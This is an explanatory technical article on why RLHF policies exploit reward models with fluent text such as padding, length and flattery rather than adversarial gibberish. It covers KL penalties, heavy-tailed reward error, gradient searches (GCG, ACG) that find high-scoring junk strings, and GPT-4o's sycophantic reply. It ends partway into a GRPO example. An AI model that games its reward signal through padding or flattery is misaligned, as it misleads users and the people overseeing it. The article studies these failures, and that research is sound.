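# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback finds fluent exploits rather than adversarial gibberish

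## How a reward model is optimized, and the two kinds of error it makes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare several answers to the same question and pick the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model, here called the policy, toward answers that score highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were among the first to apply it to a large pretrained language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and by 2022 RLHF was part of ChatGPT's training.

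A reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and training a policy against it tends to find its errors. Reward models overrate some readable text, such as long or flattering answers, and also give high scores to some meaningless strings. Policies mostly learn to exploit the reward model with readable text, although a search program run against the same model can find the meaningless strings. Something in the training procedure causes this difference.

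### From web text to a reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(*y*|*x*), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on a huge body of internet text until it predicts that text well. Supervised fine-tuning then continues this training on a small set of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such answers for InstructGPT, its series of instruction-following models. The fine-tuning set covered about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already writes fluent, more or less relevant prose. It is both the policy's starting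 point and the reference model, a frozen copy against which training measures how far the policy has moved.

For the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which they broke up into pairs. They took the fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair, with *y_w* the answer that the labeler preferred and *y_l* the other, the loss is

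$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is thus a prediction about a person. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it, and teams fix the zero point by convention. The loss also covers only answers that somebody compared. In the InstructGPT project, most of those came from supervised policies and some from policies already in reinforcement learning. Labelers had little reason to see strings of random tokens, so the loss barely constrained the scores that the network still gives them.

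On ordinary text, reward models predict human preferences fairly well but far from perfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among the labelers, who agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

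### What the training tries to maximize

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. The standard objective has two terms:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

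The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the probabilities the policy gives to text move away from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets its weight. If the policy gives an answer a hundred times the probability that the reference model does, the penalty for that answer is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), multiplied by β. An answer with the same probability under both models has no penalty. One that has become less likely has a small negative penalty, but the average over all answers can never fall below zero.

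*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for adding the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason in their earlier style experiments. People judged only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

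One can solve the objective exactly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the best possible policy:

$$\pi_\star(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and *Z* rescales the results so that they sum to one. A smaller β makes the factor steeper, and halving β squares it. With no penalty, the best policy outputs whatever text has the highest score, even if that text is meaningless. A perfect optimizer would reach these policies, but the algorithms in actual use search much more locally.

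### The policy gradient

Most RLHF runs use some version of the policy gradient, a training rule that raises the probability of sampled answers with above-average scores and lowers the rest. Its simplest form is an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, and the derivation takes one line. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. The score *r* does not depend on θ, and the gradient of any probability π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

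$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a computer can estimate it by sampling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the version for individual tokens, in which the same final score multiplies the gradient for every token in the answer. It also notes that the term ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's samples. Subtracting a baseline *b*, such as the average score, and using *r* − *b* as the weight therefore leaves the expected update unchanged. This is standard practice because it reduces noise. To include the KL penalty, one uses the penalized score, *r* − β log(π/π_ref), as the weight. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the variant behind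 InstructGPT, also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Only text that the policy has sampled affects the update. Suppose an opening compliment turns up in one answer out of a hundred and adds a point to the score. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled answers, and in a run of that size the compliment would come up some 20,000 times at its starting rate, each time with a small push upward. Suppose also that a certain string of random tokens would add a hundred points but has a probability of one in 10^500. It will never come up, and its score, however high, will have no influence on anything. (Any single meaningless string is about that improbable. Meaningless strings as a class are less so, because there are a great many of them and language models do now and then wander into one.)

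The calculation also uses only one number from the reward model for each finished answer. In the training setup of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the reward is zero until the last token, and no gradient flows back through the term that contains it. *Back to Basics* (2024) treats the whole answer as a single action with a single reward. A score of 2.1 doesn't show which word raised the score, or which different word would have raised it more. That information comes only from comparison with other answers that the policy happened to write.

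Training can still reach text that the starting model almost never produces. Each update changes the probabilities from which the next batch of answers is sampled, so such text can become common later if a series of intermediate answers leads to it, each scoring higher than the last. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) counts this ability to explore as the main benefit of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning, which only raises the likelihood of answers from a fixed set of good examples.

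### Searching with the reward model's own gradients

Gradient-guided token search can look for a reward model's worst errors without sampling from a language model. The reward model is a neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient of its score can estimate how the score would change if a different token stood at a given position. The program starts with some string, computes this gradient at every position, and shortlists a few replacements for each position that look likely to raise the score. Because swapping a token is a large change and the gradient is only a local estimate, the program then scores a batch of edited strings with the reward model, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there.

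The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), was developed for jailbreaks, to find a suffix that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden request. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied a faster variant, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), to a reward model. Neither method requires the string to be likely under any language model, and it generally isn't.

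The usual measure of that is perplexity. For an answer of *T* tokens and a language model *p*,

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the text was about as hard for the model to predict as a series of fair draws from ten tokens. Ordinary prose has low perplexity. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary at every step would have a perplexity of 50,257, and a string of random tokens can reach values of that order under a good language model. Perplexity is closely related to the KL penalty. If a policy always gave the same *T*-token answer, its penalty before multiplying by β would be *T* times the logarithm of that answer's perplexity under the reference model. By this calculation, the penalty for the highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found would be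 about 1,340 nats.

### Fluent exploits and adversarial gibberish

A fluent exploit is readable text that the evaluator scores higher than it deserves. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o replied to a user who apparently claimed to be God with "You're stepping into something very big". The reply is good English and would have a modest perplexity, but it praises a claim that called for concern. Lambert's *Lecture 9* traces the behavior to an update that had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

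Adversarial gibberish is text that no reader would take for an answer but that the evaluator scores highly. For example, Kwa and colleagues built a string token by token for Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and it scored higher than the average answer from Llama 2-chat, an ordinary chatbot.

Some cases are borderline. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Such answers are part readable and part junk, so their perplexity would fall between that of fluent text and that of gibberish.

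### Why policies find the readable errors

The common textbook account credits the KL penalty with keeping exploits fluent. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a widely used 2022 introduction from Hugging Face, explains that without the penalty, optimization can start to produce text that is "gibberish but fools the reward model". Ziegler and colleagues had also expected unconstrained training on their sentiment score to yield incoherent text. A LessWrong post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, adds that the penalty works at the level of sentences, so it can force natural-looking English and still let through long, well-written paragraphs that end in an egregious cheat.

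The KL term may well be why RLHF finds fluent exploits, but it is only one of several parts of the procedure. Kwa and colleagues concluded on theoretical grounds that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with flawed rewards. Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents set β, the weight on the KL term, to zero, although most of them take their reward from an automatic check of the result and have no reward model to exploit. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

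Reinforcement learning begins with a model that already writes well, and a slightly longer or warmer answer is far closer to what it already writes than a string of junk tokens is. If this is why training finds fluent exploits, a policy that starts out less fluent should end up producing gibberish more often.

The policy rarely samples gibberish. One explanation is that the learning rule, whatever the starting point, strengthens exploits in proportion to how often the policy samples them, and readable exploits turn up first. Lambert cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) for the more general claim that training on a model's own samples favors solutions close to the original model. However, they measured how much a model forgets of earlier tasks, so their results bear on gibberish only indirectly. If sampling is what matters, widening the range of sampled text should make gibberish appear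 even with the same starting model.

The textbook explanation is that the policy could in principle learn to produce gibberish, but the KL penalty would outweigh the gain in score. A flattering phrase adds only a few nats of KL divergence and raises the score by more than the added penalty. If this explanation is right, gibberish should appear when the penalty is removed.

If labelers keep comparing a policy's answers during training, they can correct a reward model that favors gibberish. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrained the reward model 19 times. If the policy had started to produce gibberish, labelers would have voted it down and the next reward model would have scored it lower. Readable errors can survive this process. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations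 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy can benefit from any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The team suspected that some labelers were judging accuracy quickly by looking for copied text, in which case more labels of the same kind would only have reinforced the copying.

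## Gradient search on a reward model: what gibberish scores and what it costs

The KL penalty explains the absence of gibberish only if gibberish scores high enough that a policy would produce it without the penalty, and the penalty outweighs the reward gained. Kwa and colleagues quantified the reward and KL divergence of gibberish for one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, with Llama 2-chat as the reference model.

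### The string and its price

The ACG search ran for 1,000 iterations on a context of 133 tokens, with three candidate replacements per position. The best string scored 2.2377, while Llama 2-chat's answers averaged about −0.33. Under the standard preference loss, this gap of 2.57 corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that a labeler would prefer the gibberish to an average answer.

The string's log-probability under Llama 2-chat was −1,339.70, or about −10 nats per token. A uniform distribution over Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary would give each token a log-probability of −10.4 nats, so the string was barely more predictable than noise.

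The team then asked what a policy would gain by using the string occasionally. Suppose it behaves like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and outputs the string the other 1%. With α for that share and *q* for the string's probability under Llama 2-chat, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} = \alpha\,(\log\alpha - \log q)$$

and the average score rises by α times the string's advantage over an ordinary answer. The paper's results are a cost of 13.35 nats and a gain of about 0.026.

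Those results look right, but the sums as printed don't produce them, and two of the signs appear to be misprints. The paper gives the KL divergence as 0.01 × (log 0.01 − 1,339.70), which is −13.44, but a KL divergence can't be negative. Since log *q* is −1,339.70, subtracting it gives 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70), which is 13.35. The paper gives the gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019. To get 0.0257, the average score of Llama 2-chat has to be −0.3329, so that the advantage is 2.2377 + 0.3329 = 2.5706.

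The gibberish string gains only 0.026 points for 13.35 nats of KL. A policy could use the same KL to write ordinary answers and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Keeping the top fraction *p* of the reference model's answers takes exactly log(1/*p*) nats, so 13.35 nats is enough to keep only the top 1 in about 630,000. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, those answers average nearly five standard deviations above the mean. The gibberish string would score higher only if the standard deviation of ordinary scores were below about 0.005, which is hard to believe of a working reward model.

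Comparison with the *average* answer also overstates the string's advantage, because a policy moves toward its own best answers during training. If a few ordinary answers in 630,000 already score above 2.24 on Starling, the policy would gain nothing from the string even with no penalty.

These measurements come from one search method applied to one small reward model from 2023. Starling's modest 2.57 gap shouldn't be applied to current systems, since later attacks on newer reward models have found gibberish that scores higher. The KL penalty estimates are probably less dated, since random tokens incur, if anything, a larger penalty under newer models with larger vocabularies.

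### When a string is worth its penalty

The 1% mixture is only one possible policy. To find out whether any policy would want the string, one needs the optimal one. It has the form given earlier, and the proof is short. Put both terms of the objective under one average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

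Let *Z* be the sum of π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, and let π⋆ be those same products divided by *Z*. Then

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π⋆ and lowers the objective otherwise. So π⋆ is the only optimal policy.

Now take a single string *y* with log-probability −*L* under the reference model. Let *v* be the best value of the objective that a policy can reach without ever using the string. From the formula for π⋆, the odds that the optimal policy outputs the string are

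$$\frac{\pi_\star(y)}{1-\pi_\star(y)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(y) - v}{\beta} - L\right)$$

The exponent changes sign where *r*(*y*) − *v* equals β*L*. Below that point the optimal policy almost never outputs the string, and above it the policy outputs almost nothing else. This gives the break-even rule that a string's reward advantage must exceed about β*L* for the optimal policy to favor it. Measuring the advantage from the reference model's average score can only overstate it, because *v* is at least that average (a policy identical to the reference model earns the average with no penalty).

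With β = 0.1, the Starling string would need a reward advantage of about 134 points to offset the KL penalty, but its advantage is 2.57. The optimal policy would output it less than once in 10^570 answers.

The rule also applies to a class of answers with roughly the same advantage, with *L* computed from the class's total probability. The opening compliment in the earlier example has an *L* of 4.6, so at β = 0.1 it needs an advantage of 0.46, and it has 1. The optimal policy multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and uses it in 99.6% of answers. The imaginary string of random tokens from the same example is closer to its threshold.

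| Text | *L* (nats) | Reward advantage | Advantage needed at β = 0.1 | β below which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment, in 1 answer of 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Best ACG string on Starling | 1,340 | 2.57 | 134 | 0.0019 |
| Imaginary string, 1 in 10^500 | 1,151 | 100 | 115 | 0.087 |

In the last row, where β = 0.08, the optimal policy would output the imaginary string almost every time, yet a policy gradient run would never sample it. The break-even rule can show whether the optimal policy would output gibberish, but not whether training will reach that policy.

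Applying the rule to one string at a time can overstate the relevant *L*. Any particular paragraph of good English is improbable too, with an *L* that can run to dozens of nats, but this does no harm because so many other paragraphs are just as good. If a great many junk strings scored about 2.24 on Starling, a policy could likewise spread itself over all of them, and the relevant *L* would be that of the whole class, possibly far below 1,340 nats. The figure of 1,340 is therefore an upper limit on *L* for producing some gibberish with that score. But even if *L* for the class were only 50 nats, the class would need an advantage of 5 points at β = 0.1, about twice what the string has.

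### Light tails and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues study how large a reward model's errors can get by looking at the tail of the distribution of scores it gives to answers drawn from the reference model. Very high scores are rare, and the important question is how quickly they get rarer as the score rises. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a given score falls at least exponentially as that score rises (for the bell curve, it falls much faster than that). In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, it falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, if *F̄*(*x*) is the probability of a score above *x*, the distribution is heavy-tailed when e^{*tx*}*F̄*(*x*) grows without limit for every positive *t*.

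A heavy tail defeats the KL penalty. Take all answers that score above some high threshold *t* and raise their total probability to 10/*t*. They then add at least 10 points to the average score, however high the threshold, since a share of 10/*t* is earning at least *t* each. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

Suppose the reward has a power-law tail, *F̄*(*t*) = 1/*t*³. Raising the average reward by ten points then takes 0.16 nats of KL divergence with a threshold of 1,000, and 0.0003 nats with a threshold of a million. With an exponential tail, e^{−*t*}, it takes about 10 nats at either threshold. With a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 5,000 nats at a threshold of 1,000. The heavy-tailed case is the only one of the three in which the required divergence shrinks as the threshold rises, and it shrinks toward zero.

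This is the idea behind the proof of the paper's first theorem, which states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The second theorem states that with light tails, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain, which approaches zero as the KL does. For a normal distribution, a KL divergence of *d* nats allows a gain of at most √(2*d*) standard deviations, so 13.35 nats allow at most 5.2. A third theorem extends the first to language models, provided that adding a token to a text has a definite result and that the score depends only on the finished text. Text generation meets both conditions.

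The same result follows from the formula for π⋆. The constant *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/β) under the reference model. When the reward has a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every value of the penalty coefficient β, so the objective has no maximum.

The first three theorems assume nothing about how error relates to quality. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and real quality is light-tailed, some of these high-scoring, low-KL policies are no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policies exist, but the theorem doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues expect both the score and the KL to grow instead in many runs.

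*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that could work where KL fails. The penalty is based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm, so a few enormous increases in probability dominate the order-2 version. In the power-law example, the order-2 penalty rises from 11.5 nats at a threshold of 1,000 to 18.4 nats at a threshold of a million, while the KL penalty vanishes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi penalty keeps the attainable reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included token-level attacks on the reward, higher-order versions kept the proxy score in better agreement with the true one than KL did.

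### Which kind of tail do reward models have?

A reward model's scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many strings of a given length and so there is a highest score. But they can look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy could reach, which is what matters in practice. To check for this, Kwa and colleagues had Llama 2-chat write 16,000 answers of up to 133 tokens and scored them with the reward model Starling. The scores were close to a bell curve, with a longer tail on the low side, which is harmless. The researchers also scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. The scores from a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B were approximately normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that might be a sign of a heavy tail.

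The answers from Llama 2-chat matter more here, since the theorems concern scores under the reference model. But 16,000 samples can only reveal events with a probability of at least about 1 in 16,000, which are within about 10 nats of ordinary behavior. The ACG search looked further out and found that each additional point of reward took 520 nats of KL. This is consistent with a light tail, though the search covered a tiny part of the space and a better one might find worse exploits.

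To see the heavy-tailed case, the team had to simulate it. They added random error to random quality and kept the best of *N* draws, for *N* from 1 to 65,536. With normally distributed error, quality rose steadily with *N*. In five of six runs with moderately heavy-tailed error, quality rose and then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 draws, or roughly 5 to 7 nats of selection.

They also trained a language model, Pythia 1B, with PPO. Its proxy reward was the score from a reward model, which they treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL weight automatically during training to target a small, fixed divergence. Partway through, the model wrote sensible text with too many "the"s. By the end, the proxy reward had passed a billion and the answers were full of "the".

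Here a policy learned something close to gibberish despite a KL penalty. It could do so because the score mistakenly rose with every additional "the", the most common word in English, and the policy was already sampling that word all the time. The team notes that clipping the rewards, a common practice, would have prevented this.

### Whether error and quality are independent

The evidence from Starling suggests light tails, which should help quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, real quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. A companion result gives the same guarantee for keeping only answers above a rising score threshold. Yet training against a reward model tends to ruin the answers eventually, as Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2023 with small reward models. If the tails are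 light and quality still falls, another of the proof's assumptions must be wrong.

The team suspects that the error in an answer's score is not independent of the answer's quality, since whatever pushes the score above what the answer deserves may also make the answer worse. Padding and flattery would be examples. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open ones as well.

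The theorem can fail when independence is replaced by weaker assumptions, as a small example in the paper shows. Let quality follow a standard normal distribution. For answers within one standard deviation of average quality, the reward model's error is random with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other answers it is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But very high scores now come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers get no boost from error. The paper states that average quality among the top scorers tends to 0, the overall average, as the score threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, the upper edge of the middling range, because an answer there needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. The example still shows that the theorem fails, since quality levels off at one standard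 deviation above average instead of rising without limit as it would with independent errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases of dependence between quality and error. In the first, the two are jointly normal, and quality varies more than error does. Raising the score then raises quality whatever their correlation, which only affects by how much. If quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25, 80% of a rise in the score comes from higher quality when the two are independent. A covariance of 0.2 lowers this to 73%, and one of −0.2 raises it to 94%.

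Their second case, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when quality is low, is much worse. As the score rises, quality falls to its minimum, so the result is worse than not optimizing. Quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail doesn't always mean less damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had found that even an independent error can make the correlation between score and quality negative among the top scores, if the error's tail is a heavier power law than quality's.

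This mathematics applies to any error in the reward model, including errors on fluent text. The heavy tail could consist entirely of well-written flattery. The case that Kwa and colleagues make against relying on the KL term therefore applies to readable exploits at least as much as to gibberish. Gibberish differs in adding about 10 nats of KL divergence per token, so the total depends on length.

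### Scoring every token

The KL penalty gives weak protection against short gibberish. A single nonsense token with a probability of one in a billion has an *L* of 20.7, so at β = 0.1 it needs a reward advantage of only about 2 points to offset the penalty. Outputs this short can also be searched exhaustively.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did that search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took ten open reward models from the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard, which is public. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the team scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete reply. That is about 256,000 replies for a Gemma model and 128,000 for a Llama one, including word fragments, bits of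 code, emoji and control tokens.

The highest-scoring tokens were mostly sensible words. Eight of the ten models ranked some spelling of "love" first, one ranked "LIFE" first and one "freedom". The rest of the top twenty included words such as "happiness", "compassion" and "opportunity", often several times with different capitals or spacing. On one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, about seven standard deviations above the average of about −5.3 for all tokens. That model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. A Llama model from the same developer gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of code.

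One list of the highest-scoring replies for "the greatest thing ever" did include junk. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the second-best reply was a control token that marks the end of a text, and the top twenty also included the code fragments ".Nullable", ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException".

Real words may score well partly because a reward model keeps some tendencies of the language model it was built from. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that all ten models gave higher scores to more common English words when the question asked for the "best" thing. Much of this was because cheerful words are common. With sentiment held constant, the effect remained on two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

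*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same ten models, provides stronger evidence. The Llama-based models leaned toward words about achievement and the Gemma-based ones toward words about relationships, and this difference already appeared in the pretrained language models' probabilities. It also appeared when the team trained its own reward models on both bases with identical data. If a preference between "freedom" and "love" survives reward training, a pretrained model's general preference for real words over junk might too, though neither paper tests that directly.

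The follow-up also illustrates the break-even rule. Inverting the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward that would have turned one language model into another, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, plus a constant. When the team computed this for Gemma and Llama, some of the largest rewards fell on junk tokens that neither model would ever output. A token that is a thousand times more likely in the second model than in the first gets a large reward even when both probabilities are too small to affect the output. The team had to weight the scores by probability to remove these tokens.

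Longer replies can't be searched exhaustively, so in the 2025 study the team adapted GCG to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and dropped the request for a single word. Starting from a row of x's, the search found a reply about "authentic Love" that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scores 9.68. Starting from a good answer, that there is no objectively best thing and everyone has their own preferences, it found a reply that ends "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss" and scores 9.34. When the team searched for the lowest scores instead, it found strings of unrelated code tokens that score around −16 to −17.

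These high-scoring strings are much less strange than the Starling one. They are on topic and warm, but ungrammatical. The search lost the grammar even when it started from correct English, because the reward model's score didn't favor keeping it. Christian and colleagues suggest that a reward model probably differs in this respect from the language model trained on it. The reward model evidently gives higher scores to subjectivity, affection and exclamation marks, and a policy can supply all of these in complete sentences, with each adding only a few nats of KL divergence.

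## Longer answers: the exploit that ordinary sampling offers first

Length is the best-documented of the readable features that raise a reward model's score. Early RLHF researchers noticed that answers grew longer during training and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length alone.

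### Three tasks from 2023

The team worked with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human judgments. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the one it wrote under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the worse.

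For each task, the team trained a reward model and then used PPO with β = 0.04 to train a policy. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the policy's answers on 500 new prompts with those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

| Task | Correlation of length and score | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
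|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The correlations come from groups of eight answers to the same prompt. To find the share of the gain not due to length, the team sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the average score rose within each band. On WebGPT the score rose by 0.82 points overall but by 0.02 among answers of similar length. The share not due to length was highest on Stack, probably because answers there were already near the length limit when training began.

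For the last column, the team replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly *L* tokens. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as policies trained on the learned reward models, which had taken tens of thousands of comparisons to train.

The simulated annotators may favor long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model, the win rates were 48%, 57% and 52%. On WebGPT and RLCD, those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's but won less often. The team suspects that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to find more to say. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies on these two tasks wrote even longer answers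 and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

The length-only runs also bear on gibberish. A string of random tokens of the right length would have earned the full reward. With no KL penalty, nothing in the objective favored readable text, yet the answers still won at least half of their comparisons with the fine-tuned model's, which gibberish could hardly have done. A policy that starts out fluent apparently stays fluent when the reward is merely indifferent to fluency. (This is a mild test, since gibberish earned no more than prose of the same length.)

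The longer answers are usually coherent but padded. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the fine-tuned WebGPT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy gave seven sentences, covering safety concerns and medical conditions and concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The longer answer was sometimes better, though. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the fine-tuned model picked paper and plastic cups, while the policy correctly picked iron and aluminum nails and added a long explanation.

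### How reward models learn to favor length

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as a confounder in preference data. Length may go along with whatever makes an answer good, and annotators may also prefer longer answers that are no better. The preference loss depends only on which answer won, so it can't separate these causes. A reward model that relies on length can then do well on held-out comparisons from the same source, where longer answers still tend to win, and fail when a policy starts making answers longer without improving them.

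The labels favor longer answers only weakly. In Singhal and colleagues' data, the longer answer is the preferred one in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet the correlation between length and reward score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. To see why, the team followed individual training pairs over several epochs. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed close to zero, which suggests that the reward model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when the shorter one was labeled as better. The reward models learned length more easily than most of what makes an answer good. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved their accuracy only slightly.

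Optimization then turns a slight preference for longer answers into a consistent one. If a reward model for WebGPT has learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, its loss is lowest when it scores the longer answer log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher. That gap correctly represents a slight preference, but the policy gradient favors whichever answer scores higher, which here is always the longer one. Length and score would be very highly correlated despite the small gap, because nothing else affects the score.

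Shen and colleagues also measured whether the longer answers stayed fluent. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PPO made one 7-billion-parameter policy's answers about a third longer, while their perplexity under GPT-2, a separate language model, fell from 10.1 to 9.7. By this measure, the text became slightly more ordinary as the policy exploited the reward model, although repetitive text also has low perplexity.

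### Eight sampled answers

A small invented example shows why training finds length so early. A policy writes eight answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them. Many recent training runs use GRPO, a variant of the policy gradient that works on groups like this one. It weights each answer by its normalized advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

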